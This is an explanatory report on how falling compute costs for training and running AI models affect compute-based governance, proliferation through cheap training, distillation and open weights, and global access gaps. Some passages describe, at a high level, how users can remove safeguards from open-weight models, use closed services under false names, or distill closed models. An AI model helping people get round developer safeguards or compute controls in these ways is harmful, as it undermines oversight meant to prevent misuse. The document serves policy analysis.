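# Cheaper, More Widely Available AI and the Control of Dangerous Capabilities

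## Why do the same efficiency gains widen access and weaken control?

Each year, building and running an AI model of a given ability takes less computing work. The savings come from better methods, better data and cheaper chips. They make useful AI affordable for universities, small firms and countries that could not have paid for it a few years earlier. They also weaken government controls that monitor or restrict large amounts of computing hardware, because those controls depend on powerful models needing a lot of it. Researchers and officials disagree about how to weigh the two effects, and some of the disagreement comes from treating different kinds of savings as one.

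### Training a model and running it

These models are neural networks, programs that pass data through layers of simple connected units. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight or parameter. During training, the developer feeds the network huge amounts of text, code and images, and an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the network's errors. The finished model is a file of these weights. Franzen (2026) reported in *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model* that Mistral Large 4, which the Paris company Mistral launched in October 2026, has a trillion weights but uses only 49 billion of them at any one step. Using a finished model, for example to answer a question or fix a program, is called inference.

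"Compute" means both computing work and the chips that do it. The work is measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. A common rule of thumb is that inference takes two FLOP per active parameter for every token (a word or piece of a word), and training takes six. Mistral Large 4 has 49 billion active parameters, so a 1,000-token answer takes about 2 × 49 billion × 1,000, or roughly 10^14 FLOP. One H100, a data-center chip made by Nvidia, can do that much arithmetic in less than a second.

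Training repeats that kind of sum over trillions of tokens. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI's growth, estimates that training Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's xAI, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the largest run it had on record at the time of the estimate. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) assumes in one calculation that an H100 does useful work at 30% of its top speed of 990 trillion operations a second. At that rate, a run of Grok 4's size would take one chip about 53,000 years and 100,000 chips a little over six months. This is why training a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable at a given time, is an industrial project. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, says the main stage of training occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of chips for weeks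 or months, and puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch in the hundreds of millions of dollars.

Running a copy of the finished model takes far fewer chips than training it, because the machine only has to hold the weights in memory and do the calculations for its users. Sastry and colleagues guess that one copy needs "perhaps only a few dozen chips", which now looks too high. Mistral (2025) trained an earlier model, Large 3, on 3,000 chips and published a compressed version that runs on a single machine with eight. Large 4 took about 4,000 chips and two months to train. At one byte per weight, a copy fills more than a terabyte of memory, but engineers can shrink it by storing each weight less precisely. According to *Mistral Large 4*, a guide from Unsloth, a firm that makes such compressed copies, the smallest version fits on a desktop computer with 256 gigabytes of memory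 and keeps 91% of the original's accuracy by the firm's own measure.

Inference still takes a lot of computing power in total. Popular services answer millions of people at once, and Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate from Amazon's cloud business that inference makes up 90% of its machine-learning workload. But one determined person needs only one copy of a model, not the data centers required to serve a country.

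A developer with a finished model has to decide who gets the file containing its weights. OpenAI keeps the weights of its leading models to itself and lets people use the models through ChatGPT and similar services. The developer of a closed model like these can monitor requests, block some of them and shut down accounts. Anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* that Large 4 became open-weight at the end of October 2026.

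Distillation is also a cheap way to pass on part of a model's ability without passing on the file. A developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". The Chinese company DeepSeek used worked solutions from its R1 model to improve another model, V3. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the cost of that step at about $10,000, excluding the much larger initial cost of training V3.

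Most of what cheap models do is harmless or useful. The worry is about dangerous capabilities, those that could seriously help someone cause large-scale harm, chiefly through cyberattacks or biological and chemical weapons. For example, Mistral advertises Large 4's skill at finding and reproducing software vulnerabilities as a help to defenders, who need it to patch them. Attackers need much the same skill to break in. The evidence is less direct in biology, but several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help a novice make a weapon.

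### Why governments turned to compute

A government that wants to know who is building models with such abilities, or to stop some of them, needs something it can track and restrict. Sastry and colleagues, 19 authors from OpenAI, several universities and policy institutes, made the fullest early case that compute is the best target for this. AI needs data, algorithms, compute and skilled people. Data and algorithms are information, and after publication anyone can copy them at almost no cost. The US government tried in the 1970s to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm, and failed. Compute depends on chips, which are physical objects that nobody can send over the internet and that two people cannot use at full capacity at the same time.

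Compute also roughly tracks capability, which is what governments care about. From 2010 the training compute of notable models doubled about every six months, and developers kept paying for it because larger runs reliably produced more capable models. A very large run is therefore an early warning that the resulting model may have new capabilities.

The practical case rests on four properties, the first of which is that large clusters are hard to hide. In 2024, Sastry and colleagues described clusters with tens of thousands of chips, drawing dozens of megawatts. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known AI data center now has the computing power of about 700,000 H100s and a power capacity of 1.1 gigawatts. Outsiders can follow the construction of such sites through Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, a public database built on satellite images and permits, but they need a report from the owner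 to learn which jobs run inside. Jobs that once filled a data center now take up only part of one. The original training run for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, took 90 to 100 days. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that one Microsoft site could complete 23 runs of that size every month.

Chips are also easy to withhold. Whoever holds them can cut off a user's access, and a state can forbid their sale. In October 2022, for example, the United States barred exports to Chinese organizations of the chips most relevant to AI. Sastry and colleagues call this excludability and contrast it with the difficulty of taking back a published idea.

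Compute, unlike talent, can also be counted. Multiplying the number of chips by their known speed and running time gives an upper limit on training compute. Laws can therefore set numerical thresholds. The US executive order of October 2023, since revoked, required developers to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP, and the EU's AI Act also has a threshold. Outsiders can estimate compute too, though less exactly. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five leading developers use, adding to the group's earlier estimates of who sells AI chips and who owns them.

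Finally, very few firms can make the chips. According to figures from 2024 and earlier that Sastry and colleagues collected, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactured the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML produced. Nvidia held over 90% of the market for designing data-center graphics chips, the kind most AI runs on. Controls on these few companies affect nearly everyone who buys or uses the chips. They can also leave ordinary computing unaffected, since Sastry and colleagues estimate that high-end AI chips made up fewer than one in 400,000 chips produced in 2022.

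Sastry and colleagues focus on the making of models, although the harm comes from their use, because they think use is too hard to see. One copy runs on little hardware, copies multiply freely, and thieves can steal even a closed model's weights. Sastry and colleagues compare training to uranium enrichment, a slow and conspicuous stage before the product becomes easy to move. They admit that the analogy is loose, since a capable model has far more uses than enriched uranium.

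Kembery (2024), in *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation*, calls this outlook "Big Compute" and argues that the facts it rests on are temporary. Sastry and colleagues concede much of this. They say compute controls work best when a capability takes a great deal of compute, when compute is expensive, and when the job has to run in a large data center. Better algorithms reduce the compute needed, and better chips make compute cheaper. If engineers learn to split a training run across many small sites, the job will no longer need a large data center.

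### What a tenfold saving does

In a hypothetical but realistic case, training a general-purpose model of middling ability takes 1,000 rented chips three months. At $5 per chip per hour, this costs about $11 million, and the machines draw around 1.3 megawatts. A research group then publishes a method that gets the same result with a tenth of the compute. Training the model over the same three months now takes 100 chips, about $1.1 million and 130 kilowatts.

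A university can now train such a model from scratch and study how choices made in training affect the result, which it used to leave to companies. A firm that supplies software to clinics can train one on patient records that it is not allowed to send to an outside service. A criminal group can train one that has never learned to refuse a request. The method is a few pages of text and some code, and it works equally well for all three. Its inventors could keep it secret, but then the university and the clinics would lose it too. Regulators can still see large clusters as easily as before, but this training run no longer needs one, and a hundred busy chips look like ordinary business computing.

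Efficiency gains also help the biggest spenders. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes an "access effect", which lowers the cost of reaching a given performance, from a "performance effect", which raises the performance a given budget can buy. A company that already has the 1,000 chips will probably use all of them to train a better model. So the newest abilities still tend to appear first among a few large developers, where controls on compute still reach them.

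How reassuring this is depends on whether the danger of an ability is relative or absolute. If an attacker's model is dangerous only when it outclasses what the defenders have, continued progress at the frontier helps, because defenders can use the stronger models to find and patch flaws first. This is plausible for cyberattacks but much less so for biological weapons. Instructions that let a novice make a pathogen are still dangerous when a better model exists elsewhere, and the cost of reaching the capability needed to produce them keeps falling.

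### Three routes by which an ability spreads

The criminal group in the example would probably not train a model itself. It could open an account with a closed service under a false name, or download a model that someone else had paid for. Cheaper training, cheaper use and the public release of weights all put AI in more hands, and arguments about "proliferation" often treat them as one thing. Kembery lists five items under that heading, including small models, decentralized training and open weights. Grouping them is a problem because a control that works on one may do nothing about another.

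Cheaper training raises the number of organizations that can produce a model. The controls on this are tied to hardware: export rules, reports from cloud companies, and duties that begin above a compute threshold. They apply to the producer before the model exists, and they gradually become less effective as the compute needed for a given ability falls. Distillation also lets more organizations produce capable models, but the developer needs outputs from an existing "teacher" model. If the teacher is closed, the company behind it has a chance to notice the requests and cut them off. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that distillation cannot directly produce abilities beyond those of the best existing models. It can still spread the abilities of those models, even closed ones.

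When an existing model becomes cheaper to use, more people can afford it and each of them can do more with it. Epoch AI finds that the cost of inference at a fixed level of performance has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level. If the model is closed, every request still passes through the developer's computers, so the developer can still screen users as lower prices bring in more of them. Limits on chips barely affect a single user of an existing model, but they still matter to anyone who wants to run thousands of copies at once.

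Releasing a model's weights gives everyone the result of one developer's spending, though it doesn't make training any cheaper. Nobody who downloads Large 4 has to find 4,000 chips to train it. The useful controls all come before release, in testing the model and deciding whether and when to publish it. Mistral planned roughly three weeks of testing by developers, cybersecurity specialists and government authorities before it posted the weights. After release, the developer cannot recall the weights or see what people do with them, and users can remove the safeguards more easily than on a closed service.

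The routes also build on one another. One company can spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a closed model. A competitor can then distill part of that model's ability into its own model and publish the weights, which a third company can compress until the model runs on a desktop. Only the early steps need a computing cluster that a regulator could detect.

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes the equalizing potential of open-weight models and their security risks as "inseparable". That seems right for published weights, because anyone who has the file can both adapt the model and remove its safeguards. But not every way of widening access has this problem. A closed model that becomes ten times cheaper reaches many more people, and its developer can still refuse some of them, though its users depend on that developer's prices, rules and continued goodwill.

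## How fast is the cost of a given AI ability falling?

One well-informed guess is that the training compute needed for a given AI ability now falls about tenfold a year, the same saving as in the example above, but the evidence for this is weak. Published estimates range from about 3x to 60x a year, and the gap compounds quickly. If the requirement fell 3x a year, an ability that needs 10^26 FLOP of training today would need about 4 × 10^24 FLOP in three years, or nearly five months on 1,000 H100s running at 30% of their top speed. At 10x a year, it would need 10^23 FLOP, or less than six weeks on 100 of those chips. At 60x a year, it would need 5 × 10^20 FLOP, or under three weeks on one chip. The 60x rate comes from a short period and may not last, but even 3x and 10x have very different consequences for who can build what.

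### Holding performance fixed

Researchers measure the fall by fixing a level of performance and comparing how much compute developers needed to reach it at different dates. The level is usually a score on a benchmark, a standard set of test questions. If one model took 10^25 FLOP of compute to reach a score and a model released a year later matched it with 10^24, the requirement fell 10x. Counting FLOP instead of dollars excludes savings from cheaper chips. The remaining improvement is called algorithmic progress, although it includes better training data as well as better methods. Researchers estimate the price of using a finished model separately.

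One way to estimate the rate is to plot, for each level of performance, every model that reached it with less training compute than any earlier model, and draw a line through the points. The line often depends on only a few models, so one unusual case can change its slope a lot. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and took about a fifth of the training compute. Over a year, that pace would cut the compute needed by a factor of 5^12, or about 240 million. Training methods did not improve fivefold in a month; xAI had probably used more compute than the result required. Developers also rarely publish their training compute, and a method that looks for the models that used the least compute will tend to pick out those whose compute outsiders have underestimated.

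The alternative is to fit a single equation linking compute, date and performance to all the models at once. This uses more data, but the result depends on the equation chosen. A typical one assumes that all developers are equally efficient at a given date and that a better method saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. Compute also grew steadily over the same years, so it is hard to separate the effect of better methods from that of more compute. Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI who reviewed these estimates in 2026, reports a criticism by Parker Whitfill that such assumptions may have made the rate in one of Ho's papers as much as nine times too fast, or else too slow.

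Both methods rely on benchmarks and so share their faults. Developers can tune a model to a popular test without making it equally good at real work, and the measured saving is then larger than the real one.

### Estimates for training

Most later work starts from a figure by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected 231 models from 2012 to 2023 and compared how well each one predicted the words in three standard collections of text. In their equation, a model's prediction error shrinks as its number of parameters N and its amount of training data D grow:

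error = A/N^α + B/D^β

They then assumed that each parameter and unit of data became slightly more effective each year at a constant rate, and estimated the rate that best fitted the record. The compute needed for a given error halved about every eight months, a fall of a little under 3x a year. Their margin of error was 5 to 14 months, or roughly 2x to 5x a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a similar range of 2x to 6x, citing a 2024 study. But a recalculation with updated data, which Anson Ho uses in his review, widens their margin of error to between 1.5x and 64x.

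The 2024 figure also covers only pre-training, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers now get much of their improvement from post-training, the later stage that teaches a model to follow instructions and reason at length before it answers. Because the figure leaves out post-training and uses data only up to 2023, it is probably too low for today.

Newer benchmarks do capture post-training, but models often master them within a year or two, which leaves too short a record. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got around this by combining 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability scale. They then used the equation

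capability = k × log(training compute) + b

where k is how much capability extra compute buys and b is the quality of the methods and data. Among the most capable models, b rose by about 0.297 a year. They estimated k at 0.168 from three families of Meta's Llama models, since the models in a family share the same methods and data and differ in how much compute went into them. The yearly saving is then e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6x.

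The weak point is k, because the three families contain only 12 models. If compute buys little capability, better methods have to explain more of the progress, and the estimated rate shoots up. The paper's own checks, all on the same collection of scores, gave these results:

| How Ho and colleagues estimated the rate in *A Rosetta Stone* | Fall in training compute per year |
|---|---|
| k averaged over three Llama families | 6x |
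| k from Llama 2 only | 4x |
| k from Llama 3.1 only | 20x |
| Distilled models included | 5x |
| k from all models with known compute | 2.7x |
| One regression on compute and release date | 20x |
| Lines through the cheapest models at each level | 10x (median; individual levels from 2x to 400x) |

One team with one data set can get estimates anywhere from 3x to 20x by making different but defensible choices, so much of the disagreement in the literature does not come from differences in the models or periods studied.

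The highest published figures come from trend lines through the cheapest models at each performance level. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, uses such lines for models released from 2023 to 2025. The median across performance levels was a 16x fall per year, and an average using weights Scher chose himself was about 60x. The median seems safer, since one level shows a fall of 30,000x a year. Scher expected a 20x fall over the following year, with an 80% interval from 2x to 200x.

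Scher states that he is measuring how fast developers catch up with a result that somebody has already achieved. Catching up is easier than getting there first, because a follower knows the result is possible, can read about some of the methods, and can train on the leader's outputs. The rate of catching up also matters most for the spread of abilities.

Differences between developers widen the gap further. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, compared 809 models on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam. They found that improvements shared by the whole field cut the compute needed for a given score by 7.5x between early 2023 and late 2024, or a little over 3x a year. The training compute of the smallest model able to reach one modest score fell much faster, by 50x over about two years among major developers and by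 nearly 8,000x when small developers were included. Even after accounting for release date and training compute, some models were more than 40 times as efficient as others from the same company.

The lowest cost anyone has achieved can therefore fall much faster than the average of 3x a year. That lowest cost matters most if the cheapest method is published or copied. But some of those very cheap models may have been narrowly tuned for the exam, so 8,000x is a poor guide to the cost of general ability.

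After reviewing most of this work, Anson Ho estimates the current rate at around 10x a year, including post-training (80% interval: 2x to 50x), though he says he might give a different number on another day. As a check, he cites a comparison of GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model that OpenAI trained with about the same compute. The newer model does much better on a general knowledge exam, and the difference implies a gain of 2x to 5x a year. So 10x a year is a reasonable working figure for catching up, but a planner should also consider what happens at 3x.

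Better estimates would help other forecasts as well. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) modeled whether AI could keep accelerating its own development with no additional chips or human researchers. Uncertainty about the rate of efficiency progress accounted for 45% of the uncertainty in the model's result, more than all the other inputs combined.

### Where the savings come from

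If efficiency improved 10x a year, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times more efficient than GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier. Anson Ho finds that figure suspicious because the two models' algorithms are not very different.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, looked for the missing gains by experiment. They ran ablations, changing one component of a small modern model at a time and measuring how much compute each version needed to reach the same error. Most of the improvements reduced the compute needed by less than 2x. All of them together, including the change of basic architecture since 2012, reduced it by 7.9x. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7x, so the improvements partly overlap. Estimates from other research for better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens, and designs that use only part of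 the network at each step brought the total to about 76x. The rate in the 2024 study by Ho and colleagues implies 22,000x for the same period.

Much of the gap closed when they repeated the comparison at several sizes, using LSTMs, an older design for processing text, and transformers, which replaced them after 2017 and underlie today's language models. To reach an easy error level, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer. To reach a harder level, which took both designs more compute, it needed 29 times as much, so the transformer's advantage grows with scale. Extending the trend to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for notable models in 2023, gives a total gain of 3,360x. Two changes make up 88% of this gain, measured in logarithms so that multiplied gains add up: the switch to transformers, and a correction published in 2022 to the rule for dividing a compute budget between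 a larger model and more training data.

This result rests on a very long extrapolation. According to Anson Ho, the experiments stopped at about 10^18 FLOP, and below 10^17 for the LSTMs. The LSTM trend therefore has to be extended by a factor of more than 100,000 in compute, so a small error in its slope becomes a large error in the total. Gundlach and colleagues found that the same two changes still made up most of the gain when they varied the difference in slopes by 25%. But hardly anyone has tuned LSTMs for large runs, and better tuning might narrow the difference. Gundlach and colleagues did not test data or post-training themselves.

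If these estimates are right, developers with large budgets have gained far more from new methods than developers with small ones. At 10^16 FLOP, the gain over the decade may have been only 20x, less than the 32x the researchers expect from better hardware over ten years. Universities and criminal groups could still have benefited, because the scales with larger gains are within their reach. One H100 does 10^16 FLOP of useful work in about half a minute, and 100 of them can do 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, where the estimated gain reaches thousands, in about five days. The dependence on scale would protect against small groups only if the next big improvements produce their gains at scales those groups cannot reach.

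It also shows that the yearly rate depends on which older model is used for comparison. A series of ever larger transformers with the latest design appears to gain about 63% in efficiency each year when compared with an LSTM, but has a constant 2x advantage over an ordinary transformer. A steep historical trend therefore does not guarantee any saving over the methods developers already use.

Better data is the main rival explanation. Beren Millidge makes the case in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*. Early language models learned from raw web pages, while current ones learn from carefully filtered text and text that other models generated for training. Developers also pay a great deal for data. One supplier, Surge AI, had more than $1 billion in revenue.

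Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, took a published model design and a public data set for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained models on combinations of the two, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10^19 FLOP, switching from the 2019 data to the 2025 data helped as much as using 12x the compute, and switching from the 2019 design to the 2025 design helped as much as using 3.7x. Changing both together reduced the compute needed for a given score by 1.57x a year, or about 15x over six years.

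That is well below 3x a year, and they give several reasons. Their models were small, their benchmarks were easy, and they did not test better ways of splitting text into tokens. Small models may benefit more from careful data filtering, because they have little room for useless material, so the advantage of data could shrink at larger scale. They also warn against dismissing the work on design, much of which stopped large training runs from breaking down. That does not show up as a saving in FLOP, but it made the largest models possible. Data and scale probably both contributed to the frontier models of recent years, but this experiment and the one by Gundlach and colleagues are too small to settle how much each did.

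Distillation is a particularly effective way to improve training data. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the compute used to train the teacher. As Anson Ho points out, estimates of algorithmic progress normally count only the student's final training run, so they leave out the teacher's compute. Distillation does save compute for developers who are catching up, but the first developer to reach that level of performance could not have saved compute this way.

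It is not clear how much of the measured trend comes from distillation. In *A Rosetta Stone*, Ho and colleagues estimated a rate of 6x a year without models known to be distilled and 5x with them, so distillation does not seem to explain the fast rates by itself. But the comparison is rough because developers often don't disclose whether they used a teacher model.

### The price of using a model

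For people who only use models, the relevant cost is the price of an answer. Epoch AI earlier found that the price per token for a given level of ability fell by between 9x and 900x a year, including 40x a year for GPT-4's level on a set of science questions. The price per token can mislead, because newer reasoning models write many more tokens before they answer, so a model can be cheaper per token and still cost more per question.

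Later work measures the cost of the whole test. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) summarizes an Epoch AI report, *The plunging price of thought*. The report tracked the cheapest way to reach a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. The price fell by 47% a quarter, or a factor of about 13 a year. It fell faster for mathematics (16x to 19x a year) than for game-based puzzles (7x to 10x).

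The main example is GPQA Diamond, a PhD-level multiple-choice exam in physics, chemistry and biology. In January 2025, a new OpenAI reasoning model scored 75% at a cost of about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna scored as well for $0.0004 a question, a 725x fall in price. This is an extreme case, since at the average rate of 13x a year the price would have fallen by less than 50x in the same time.

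Prices fall fastest just after a level of performance is first reached, at a rate of 75x a year, and slow to 4.7x a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that the first company to offer a new level can charge a premium until competitors arrive. If so, part of the early drop is a shrinking profit margin. Nils Lehr, a reader of their summary, objected that some of the fall may also be subsidy, because investors are covering large losses at AI companies.

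Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, tried to separate technical improvement from these market effects. They calculated what each model cost to run on three benchmarks by combining archived prices from April 2024 to November 2025 with records of how many tokens the model used. They kept only the models that offered a better score or a lower price than anything before them. For a given score, they estimated that the price fell 5.3x a year on GPQA Diamond and 11.7x on AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests software repair, the central estimate was 4.7x, but with only 13 data points they could not rule out that there had been no fall.

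Gundlach and colleagues then looked at open-weight models alone. Any company with suitable chips can sell access to such a model, so competition should keep its price close to the cost of running it. Prices for these models fell about 4.6x a year on both GPQA Diamond and AIME. After dividing out the yearly improvement in hardware performance per dollar, they attribute the remaining 3x or so to algorithmic progress. This is the most careful attempt to isolate the technical part of the price decline, but the result depends heavily on which models are included. When they included every open-weight model, not only those offering the best value, the price on GPQA Diamond fell just 1.2x a year, less than the gain from hardware. They think this is because developers of the other models had different goals, such as speed.

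This 3x, which covers running finished models in 2024 and 2025, has no direct connection with the 3x a year that Ho and colleagues found for pre-training models up to 2023. The two costs can also move in opposite directions, because a developer can spend extra compute training a small model so that it is cheap to run.

The gap between 13x and the lower figures in *The Price of Progress* is not very troubling, because the studies cover different benchmarks and dates, and the rate varies a great deal with the level of performance. On GPQA Diamond, Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost fell 31x a year for the highest band of scores and 1.7x for the lowest. This fits the steep early drops that Roodman and Bye describe. The fast rates are relevant to somebody who wants an ability that was new last year. Most of the fall in cost has already happened for abilities that are several years old.

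### Why the best models cost more to run

The price of the best result has been rising, even as the price of a fixed result falls. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the top-scoring model on their benchmarks rose between 3x and 18x a year. The best models have become larger and write much longer chains of reasoning before answering. OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run one version of its o3 model on ARC-AGI, a test of visual puzzles.

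Both trends can hold at once because the record score keeps rising. Suppose the price of a given amount of inference falls 10x in a year, but the next small improvement in the record takes 100 times as much inference. Matching last year's record would then cost a tenth of what it cost at the time, while setting the new one would cost ten times that original amount. On GPQA Diamond, roughly half of the measured progress was associated with higher spending on inference. The share was much smaller in mathematics and software repair, possibly because post-training improved those skills without making each answer more expensive.

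Training follows the same pattern. Each year it costs less to train a model that matches earlier frontier models, even as developers at the frontier pay more to stay there. Mertens and colleagues attribute 80% to 90% of the performance of frontier models to the amount of compute used to train them, and the training compute of the top-scoring model in their data grew almost 5,000-fold within about two years.

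A high price can therefore keep a new ability out of most people's hands, but probably not for long. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* similarly argues that the high inference costs of reasoning models are unlikely to last, because the price of a given capability drops quickly. If a $3,000 task became cheaper at the average rate in Roodman and Bye's data, it would cost about $230 after one year and $18 after two.

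## Who gains when capable AI becomes cheap, and who is still left out?

AI use is rising in nearly every country, but by more percentage points in rich countries than in poor ones. Lower prices help people who could not afford AI, but Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* estimates that nearly four billion people lack the basics AI depends on, such as electricity and an internet connection. The case for wide access is strong, but part of it is a case for investing in infrastructure and education.

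### What access takes

People who call for "access" to AI may mean using a model through someone else's service, running a copy on their own machines, adapting a copy to their needs, or training a model from scratch. These options differ enormously in cost and in how much independence they give.

| | What it takes | What the user still depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Using a service | A phone or computer, a connection, a language the model handles well, often a subscription | The developer's prices, rules and willingness to serve the country |
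| Running a copy | A machine with enough memory, steady electricity, someone to maintain it; no connection after the download | Hardware suppliers, and developers who keep publishing weights |
| Adapting a copy | The same, plus text or speech in the right language, machine-learning skills and some rented chips | The same, plus whoever rents out the chips |
| Training from scratch | Hundreds or thousands of chips for weeks or months, a very large data set, a specialist team | Chip makers, and often a foreign cloud company |

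Some people can now realistically run a capable model at home. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025), the best open-weight models that fit on one consumer graphics card trailed the frontier by a year or less. Epoch AI concludes that such models are accessible to billions of people. That seems too generous, because a top consumer card costs at least $2,000, more than the average yearly income in a low-income country. Many people could share one machine at a school or clinic that has electricity and someone who can fix the machine.

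### Who uses AI today

The broadest figures come from Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026), which estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product in a given period. Microsoft adjusts usage data collected by its own software for each country's population, internet access and mix of devices. The estimates probably depend most on this adjustment in countries where people mainly use phones. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026) reported the following quarter's figures in *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%*.

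| Period | Global North | Global South | Gap in percentage points | North ÷ South |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 | 1.75 |
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 | 1.75 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 | 1.79 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 | 1.78 |

Microsoft describes this as a widening divide, which is true in percentage points, but the ratio between the two groups has hardly changed because use grew by about a quarter in both. If poorer countries are following the same path a few years behind, the gap in points will widen for a while and then close, but it will remain if their use levels off early. A year of data is too little to tell which is happening. The measure also counts someone who asked a chatbot one question the same as someone who works with it all day.

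Internet access explains around half of the gap in AI use between the North and the South. About 90% of people in the North are online, compared with 66% in the South. Dividing AI users by internet users gives a smaller gap, with roughly 31% in the North and 23% in the South. Digital skills are also less common in the South (48% against 70%), and cheaper models do little to improve either internet access or skills.

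Language is an obstacle that better models can remove. Microsoft finds lower AI use in countries such as Malawi and Laos, where most people speak languages with little digital text, even after adjusting for income and internet access. Between two generations, OpenAI's models improved from about 50% to about 80% on a general knowledge exam in Japanese, which cut the gap with English from 20 points to 9. AI use in Japan has since grown quickly. Microsoft attributes part of this growth to the models' better Japanese, though new national policies took effect over the same period. Japan is also rich and has a huge amount of digital text, so the same may not happen in Malawi.

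Usage data published by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, show that countries with 1% higher income per person have 0.7% higher Claude use per person. At that rate, a country ten times as rich would use Claude about five times as much per person. Strauss (2026) reanalyzed the data in *Does GDP per Capita Really Predict AI Adoption?* and found that the relationship does not hold among middle-income countries, where much of the world's population lives. Income is therefore a poor guide to which of those countries will adopt AI quickly.

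It is also unclear whether countries that use Claude less are catching up. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *India Ranks Among Top Claude Users But Anthropic Flags Widening AI Divide* quotes Anthropic's researchers as seeing no evidence in late 2025 that the gap was narrowing or widening. A few months later, Anthropic (2026) reported that the top 20 countries' share of use, adjusted for population, had risen from 45% to 48%. Claude is one company's closed service, so a country could rank low on this measure while its developers download free models. Work is the most common use of Claude overall, but Anthropic found that coursework use is highest in the countries with the lowest income per person.

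### Who has the chips

Chips are far more unevenly spread than users. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, leaving about 18% for everyone else. The World Bank calculates that high-income countries held 97% of the capacity of the 500 fastest supercomputers in June 2025. It also finds that the United States has 20,000 times as many secure internet servers per person as low-income countries, a rough indicator of the gap in ordinary computing infrastructure.

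Most governments could not train a large model at home even if they had the money and staff. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports that Oxford researchers found AI chips that any customer can rent in the public cloud in only 33 countries, and hardware suitable for training in 24. In Africa, Cassava Technologies plans five data centers with support from Nvidia and Google. The project's $500 million budget, reported in TechRepublic's *Global Divide*, is in the same range as the cost of developing one leading model. The Decoder reports that Cassava itself estimates the centers will meet a fraction of the continent's needs.

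Renting chips abroad gets around some of this, as does adapting an existing model. *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, from the Washington think tank CNAS, finds that most countries with a national model project tailor an open-weight model to their own languages and culture, at a fraction of the cost of training one from scratch. Some train their own models below the frontier, and CNAS counted 21 such projects in June 2026, more than double the number at the end of 2024.

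### Why developers choose open-weight models

Many of the models that developers adapt are Chinese. Hugging Face (2026), the main platform for sharing models, reports that Chinese models made up 41% of its downloads over the year to spring 2026. USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), a paper from a US congressional commission, reports that developers had published more than 100,000 adapted versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on the platform by March. Munga (2026), in *China and the United States Are Running Different AI Races in Africa*, puts the number at more than 150,000, against 83,000 for Google's models. Alibaba claims over 300,000 (Fortune, 2026). Downloads and adapted versions are loose measures of real use, since an automated system can download the same file thousands of times and many adapted versions have hardly any users.

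Price is the reason companies give most readily for using open-weight models. The head of the software firm Kong told Axios, in *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026), that use of these models had surged because flagship models are "too expensive". Mozilla's technology chief said cheaper models are good enough for many routine tasks and can cost up to 50 times less. Kyle Chan of Brookings estimates that Chinese models offer about 90% of an American model's capabilities. He also says users can run them on their own computers and customize them with their own data, which matters to a hospital or law firm that can't send its files to an outside service.

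Some American firms have already switched to Chinese models. *China's Open, Application-Focused AI Framework Is Winning Over Global Enterprises*, an opinion piece in the Chinese business outlet Yicai Global, lists several. Lindy, a start-up that sells AI assistants, moved from Anthropic's models to DeepSeek's in June 2026. Thomson Reuters reportedly spent $40 million building its own model on Qwen. That is a large sum for most organizations, but far less than the hundreds of millions it costs to build a leading model from scratch.

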